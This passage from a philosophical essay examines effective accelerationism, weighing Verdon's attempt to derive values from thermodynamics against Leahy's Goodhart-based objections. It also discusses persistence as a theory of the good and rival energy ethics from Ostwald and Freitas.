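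Energy use is a good example of such a measure. Countries that use very little energy tend to be poor, and when they get more of it they can run refrigerators, water pumps and hospitals. In that range, higher energy use goes with longer lives. But Iceland uses roughly four times as much energy per person as Japan, largely because it smelts aluminium, and Icelanders don't live any longer than the Japanese. A planner who chose among a thousand possible futures by looking only at energy use would probably pick one in which people put everything they could into using more energy, including the money for parks and the time they might have spent with their friends. This could happen even if the planner didn't dislike parks, because parks don't count towards the total.

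Leahy therefore has a reason, based on Goodhart's law, to examine extremes here that he wouldn't have for every casual statement of a goal. The harder we optimize a measure, the further it can diverge from what we cared about, and e/acc advises optimizing as hard as possible. Leahy also expects that a superintelligent AI would pursue its goals much harder than any human institution can, so he treats the extreme case as a forecast as well as a thought experiment. Verdon and others who doubt that forecast have less reason to find the extreme case persuasive.

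The law has less force against modest claims. A country without reliable electricity can build power stations for decades before more energy stops improving welfare, and the same may be true of much technology in rich countries. Someone who wants faster progress because it has made people healthier and freer can accept everything Leahy argued about vacuums, puppies and the universe, and still disagree with him about how dangerous AI is.

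## Can e/acc answer the objection?

Leahy's argument means that Verdon needs something better than step 3, the premise that we ought to want what physics favours. Verdon's 2026 interview with Manifold contains two candidates, one based on survival and one on a new account of what "good" is. He could also give up deriving values from physics and simply say that he wants growth, as he nearly did in the debate.

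### "Accelerate or die"

Verdon pictures every gene, idea, company and culture as a competitor for a place in the future. Their surroundings keep changing, so those that don't change become less suited to them and eventually disappear. Hsu supplied a political version, in which half the world slows AI down, the other half speeds it up, and the slower half becomes irrelevant. This has some historical support. When American steamships arrived off Edo in 1853, Japan's rulers, who had restricted foreign contact for over two centuries, had no navy that could turn them away. Verdon also looks much further ahead, to the next large asteroid, which only a technologically advanced civilisation could deflect.

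This is conditional advice, like "if you want the dough to rise, keep it warm", and it doesn't require the universe to have a will. If the facts are right, it's good advice for anyone who wants to last. But the desire to last has to come from the listener. The Shakers, an American religious movement, require all their members to be celibate. They numbered several thousand in the nineteenth century and have a handful of members today. A Shaker could agree with everything Verdon says about selection and still keep the vow, because leaving descendants was never the vow's purpose.

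People who do want to last still have to decide what should last. Hsu raised the case of someone who wants human beings in particular to continue and would take no comfort in a superior replacement. Verdon answered in terms of mutual information, a measure of how much we can learn about one thing by looking at another. He said that humans will slowly die out if they stay the same, but that if they change very fast, their descendants will share less and less information with them. He expects people to try every route, including gene editing and merging with machines. Physicists could perhaps measure the shared information, but that wouldn't determine how much is enough. A Roman who loved Latin might be delighted by Italian or might regard it as the death of the language, and we couldn't settle which reaction is correct by counting the words the two languages share.

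The facts also need a qualification, because changing too fast can kill a lineage. Molnupiravir, a drug for Covid-19, works by making the virus mutate so fast that its copies stop functioning. Horseshoe crabs, meanwhile, have survived while looking much as they did before the dinosaurs. Selection favors a pace of change that a lineage can survive, and Leahy's complaint is that humanity may not survive racing ahead with AI.

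"You don't actually have the power to stop progress," Verdon told Hsu, and he ties progress to the second law. He also said that the gloom about AI needs a counterbalancing force, that the world is "way more steerable than you think", and that a world government could stifle innovation. If progress is inevitable, it is unclear why it needs a movement. A reasonable answer is that advocates could be part of how progress happens, and could change its timing. Lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for the telephone at the US patent office on the same day in 1876, so the telephone was probably coming whoever built it, but somebody still had to build one. Yet if progress is certain whether or not people join the movement, bringing it about can't be their reason to join. How soon it comes, who benefits and how many people get hurt are still open. Verdon half accepts this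 when he says that we can at least avoid "unnecessary suffering" on the way, but the second law doesn't help us weigh speed against suffering.

A bolder version of the reply treats survival as proof of worth. In *Debate with @lumpenspace (AI Accelerationist)*, Shapira discussed this with an accelerationist who goes by Lumpenspace and cares more about intelligence than thermodynamics. Lumpenspace puts the chance that biological humans disappear at around 30%, probably within a couple of generations, and is content with that. He argued that whoever understands the world better gains an unbeatable advantage. Shapira, who fears extinction, objected that people who reason this way end up endorsing whatever conquers everything, even if it has no more value than a cancer. Lumpenspace replied that highly intelligent minds won't have boring goals. He agreed that a universe full of paperclips, the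 standard example of a worthless goal that a powerful AI might pursue, would have no value, but said it wouldn't happen.

That answer matters more than the forecast. If survival were enough to make something good, a victorious paperclip-maker would be good, and Lumpenspace agrees that it wouldn't be. His own standard is roughly that the future should be interesting, and he predicts that the winners will meet it. He also pointed out that an Australopithecus, an early relative of ours, would have found a modern city terrifying, and that we're glad such creatures never got to fix our goals for us. We are glad, but any winner capable of gladness would be glad to have won, so its gladness is poor evidence that it deserved to win.

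### Is persistence what "good" means?

Verdon's more ambitious reply is a rival theory of value. He rejects the view, popular in effective altruism (the movement whose name e/acc plays on), that we should maximise pleasure and minimise suffering. He thinks pain signals that we may be about to die, or to lose a chance of passing on our genes or ideas. Pleasure and pain together are a "biased and noisy estimator" of how long we and our legacy will persist. People who chase pleasure for its own sake therefore end up with slot machines, addictive videos and drugs. He argues that it would be better to aim at persistence itself, which physicists can measure. This is a clever use of Goodhart's law against the other side, since pleasure-seekers are now the ones who have mistaken a measure for the target.

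But an estimator's bias is the difference between its average value and the true value of the quantity it estimates, so nobody can work out the bias before choosing the quantity. Pleasure and persistence are biased estimators of each other. Long lives, for example, usually contain more enjoyment, but some are miserable. Natural selection explains why we feel pleasure, but as with friendship, the explanation doesn't settle whether we should care about pleasure or persistence.

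Almost everyone thinks there is an excellent reason to give morphine to a patient who has days to live and whose pain no longer warns of anything doctors can prevent. If pain mattered only as information about survival, nobody would have a reason to give it.

Verdon likens critics who find his theory insufficiently human-centred to the people who yelled at Galileo for moving the Earth from the centre of the universe. The comparison has some force, since people have often cared only about their own kind and later felt ashamed of it. But Galileo had observations to support his view, such as the full set of phases of Venus he saw through his telescope, which Ptolemy's Earth-centred arrangement ruled out. Verdon has not named an observation that would differ depending on whether persistence or happiness were the good. An ethics based on feeling also isn't especially human-centred. In the same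 interview, Verdon mocks effective altruists for their concern about shrimp farms, which is hard to reconcile with faulting people for thinking only of humans.

Moore's open question gives a more direct test. Imagine two civilisations that each use 10^16 watts, enough for Type I on the Kardashev scale, and each last ten million years. They are equally good at predicting and controlling their surroundings. One consists of beings who enjoy music, miss their friends and fear pain. The other consists of machines that have never felt anything. The two tie on Verdon's measures, yet it plainly makes sense to ask whether they are equally good. That question would be silly if "good" simply meant "persistent and powerful".

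He could reply that the second civilisation is impossible, since the 2022 *Notes* predicted that unconscious intelligence would lose out. But the question makes sense whether or not that forecast is right. Or he could accept the tie. But if the machines used 1% more power, the unfeeling civilisation would lead by about 0.0004 on the Kardashev scale. Anyone who takes the scale as the measure of good should then prefer that civilisation, and should replace the first one with it if they could.

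A possible example of such a case is a pair of stars in which a dense star pulls gas off its companion. *The Beginning and the End* (2013), Vidal's doctoral thesis on cosmology and the meaning of life, raised the possibility that some of these pairs are living things that feed on stars. Some give out thousands of times as much power as the Sun. If Vidal were right, they would do very well by Verdon's criteria, but we still wouldn't know whether that was good.

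Verdon doesn't seem to believe that persistence is all that matters. When Hsu asked what would happen if the doomers won, he described a world government with a monopoly on AI that manipulates people into consenting to anything. He called this "no way to live" and said he would rather die than let it happen. He added that such a world might fail to stop an asteroid, so perhaps he also thinks it would be less likely to persist. But his saying he would rather die suggests that this isn't his main objection.

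Ethical naturalists would let him set Moore's test aside, as people do when they identify water with H2O. But chemists accepted that identity because it explained things, such as why passing an electric current through water produces two volumes of hydrogen for every volume of oxygen. Persistence would have to explain our moral judgments in a similar way, and it partly does. It fits the thought that food, health and knowledge are good and that murder is bad, but it fits badly with the morphine and tyranny examples, and with a patient whom doctors could keep alive for decades in permanent unconsciousness.

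Philippa Foot's *Natural Goodness* (2001) is perhaps the nearest thing in modern philosophy to a biological ethics, but it doesn't help Verdon much either. Foot judged each living thing by how its species lives. By that standard, deep roots are good in an oak, but nothing follows about how many oaks there should be or whether anyone should plant them on other planets.

### Growth as a choice

Verdon could avoid the objection by not deriving his values from thermodynamics. Saying "I want life and intelligence to spread across the galaxy" involves no fallacy, and plenty of people find the prospect thrilling. He moved in this direction when he briefly conceded in the debate that free energy and growth were not his only terminal values. But if he chooses his values, he can't keep suggesting that his opponents are fighting the laws of nature, because they may want other things, or the same things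 in different proportions.

Turing Church's *Effective accelerationism (e/acc) is good* (2023), a sympathetic newsletter post, reports that Verdon called e/acc a framework that others can fork, as programmers copy a project's code and take it in a new direction. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, had already proposed a fork called d/acc, which prioritizes technologies that help people defend themselves over those that help them attack. The second law of thermodynamics applies equally to Verdon and Buterin, so it can't explain why their views differ.

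Without the thermodynamics, e/acc is a set of arguments about how to run a civilisation, and these took up far more of the debate than moral philosophy did. In ML Street Talk's recording, the chapter on institutions and regulation alone runs for 36 minutes.

Verdon's argument for variety starts from a standard problem in computer science, whether to keep using the best option you know or to explore others that may be better. He argues that a central authority can try only so many things, however clever it is, whereas a market has many people searching at once. The biggest discoveries, in his view, come from outliers. Hsu suggested a compromise, keeping as much variety as possible while minimizing the small chance of a catastrophe for humans. Verdon said that this can't be done, because the great successes are extreme events too, and a society that suppresses extremes becomes too rigid to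 adapt.

That is too strong as a general rule. Regulators ground unsafe aircraft, yet engineers still design new aircraft. Verdon also compares AI with the stock market, where people who stay out are safe but never get richer. The comparison works only for losses that leave you something to invest. Suppose a bet triples your stake nine times out of ten and otherwise loses all of it. If you stake everything 30 times running, your average return is nearly nine trillion times your original stake, but your chance of having anything left is about 4%. A thousand investors who each risk a little of their savings should take this bet, but a civilisation that can't start again should refuse to stake everything on it. Verdon and Leahy disagree about whether advanced AI resembles the bet, which is a question of fact.

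The argument about power is stronger. Verdon and Hsu reason that stopping AI everywhere would require controlling every data centre and basement on Earth, since a single holdout could race ahead. Such a system would attract people who want power for themselves, and whoever seized it would control everything. Even if the people who set it up were decent, they wouldn't be in charge forever. Verdon therefore wants open-source models and privately owned computers to spread AI widely, so that no company or country gets far ahead. He suggests a right to computing power modelled on the Second Amendment, which protects Americans' right to bear arms. Critics can answer that wide access is dangerous wherever attack is easier than defence, as it may be with engineered viruses.

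Nobody needs a view about the will of the universe to weigh these arguments. They rest on a dislike of tyranny and stagnation that most people share, and on disputed facts about markets, governments and AI. They also allow for compromise. Verdon told Manifold that he used to favour pure decentralisation but now thinks we need some balance, perhaps with a few broad rules from the top, much as a central bank sets an interest rate and leaves the rest to companies. He still wants no AI regulation for now.

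One viewer, who took timestamped notes on the whole debate, was exasperated that Verdon would say something very reasonable, switch a minute later to a far stronger claim, and then often switch back, sometimes insisting that the reasonable part was all e/acc was asking for. The viewer liked the modest claims and thought the picture of the world behind them was close to Leahy's. Two years later, Verdon gave an account of his online persona that partly explains the switching. He said that social media rewards extremes, so he created the character Beff Jezos to take the opposite extreme from prevailing opinion, in the hope of a synthesis later. This makes sense as a tactic, but anyone judging e/acc has to treat the two sets of claims separately, because the is–ought objection defeats the derivation of morality from physics but not the case for open-source AI.

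### Other morals from the same physics

Verdon is far from the first to look for an ethics in thermodynamics. Wilhelm Ostwald, who won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in 1909, published *The Energetic Imperative* in 1912. His rule was to waste no free energy and to get as much use from it as possible, since energy that has turned into waste heat is gone for good. On these grounds he campaigned for an international language and standard paper sizes, and against war, though in October 1914 he signed a manifesto supporting Germany's war. In 1979 Robert Freitas, later known for his work on nanotechnology, proposed in *Xenology*, a book about extraterrestrial life, that intelligent beings should act to minimise entropy.

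These rules conflict over what to do with the Sun, almost all of whose light leaves the solar system unused. Verdon wants to collect that light, and Ostwald presumably would have too, provided that people had a use for it. A follower of Freitas might instead want to divide the Sun into two equal stars, if engineers could do it, because small stars burn their fuel much more slowly than large ones. By a standard rule of thumb, the pair would give out less than a fifth of the present light and last nearly six times as long. Anyone who wants as little entropy as possible over the next few billion years should favour the split, but anyone who wants to climb the Kardashev scale should oppose it, because it would cut the sunlight available to us by more than 80%. If we could live on the dimmer light, anyone who wants civilisation to persist should probably support the split too. Verdon wants both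 to climb the scale and to see civilisation persist, so his own aims conflict here.

Ostwald, Freitas and Verdon could agree on every prediction about the Sun and still recommend different things, because each has added his own bridge premise: Ostwald prized usefulness, Freitas prized order and Verdon prizes growth. Disagreement alone doesn't prove that there is no right answer, since scientists disagree too. But scientists can usually name a measurement that would settle the matter, and measuring the Sun's entropy more precisely would not bring these three any closer to agreement. If the same physics is compatible with premises that contradict one another, it can't be the source of any of them.

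Some people who look to the cosmos for values would resist this. Vidal's *The Beginning and the End* has a section titled "The Fallacious Naturalistic Fallacy", and he hopes to offer people a meaning of life "in harmony with cosmic evolution". The same chapter sets out evolutionary values as trade-offs, such as stability against adaptability and competition against cooperation. Trade-offs seem to describe the problem better than a single quantity to maximise does. But somebody still has to choose the balance, and harmony with evolution doesn't narrow the choice much, because evolution has produced animals as different as cheetahs and tortoises.

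### Caution needs values too

The is–ought objection does not show that acceleration is bad. Malaria kills roughly 600,000 people a year, most of them young children. A technology that ended it a year sooner would save about that many lives, and someone who wants faster progress for this reason has a good bridge premise, that we ought to save lives.

Leahy's case for caution needs one as well. "Advanced AI might kill everyone" doesn't imply that we should slow down until we add how bad extinction would be and what we should give up to avoid it. Take some invented numbers. Suppose a ten-year pause would lower the chance of extinction from 10% to 5%. With eight billion people alive, that saves 400 million lives on average. About 600 million people die in a decade, and suppose that without the pause AI would have prevented three-quarters of those deaths, or 450 million. Someone who counts only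 people alive today should then reject the pause, by a narrow margin. Someone who also counts the generations who would never exist after an extinction should accept it easily. These two people agree on every fact. (The facts can still decide the matter. If the pause lowered the risk from 20% to 5%, both should accept it.)

Most people share the value that Leahy needs most, that human extinction would be terrible, but some don't. Hsu told Verdon that if an ape-like creature is still in charge in the far future, something will have gone very badly wrong. Lumpenspace is content with his estimate of 30%. His disagreement with people like Leahy isn't about the number, so evidence that the true figure was 60% would give him no reason to slow down.
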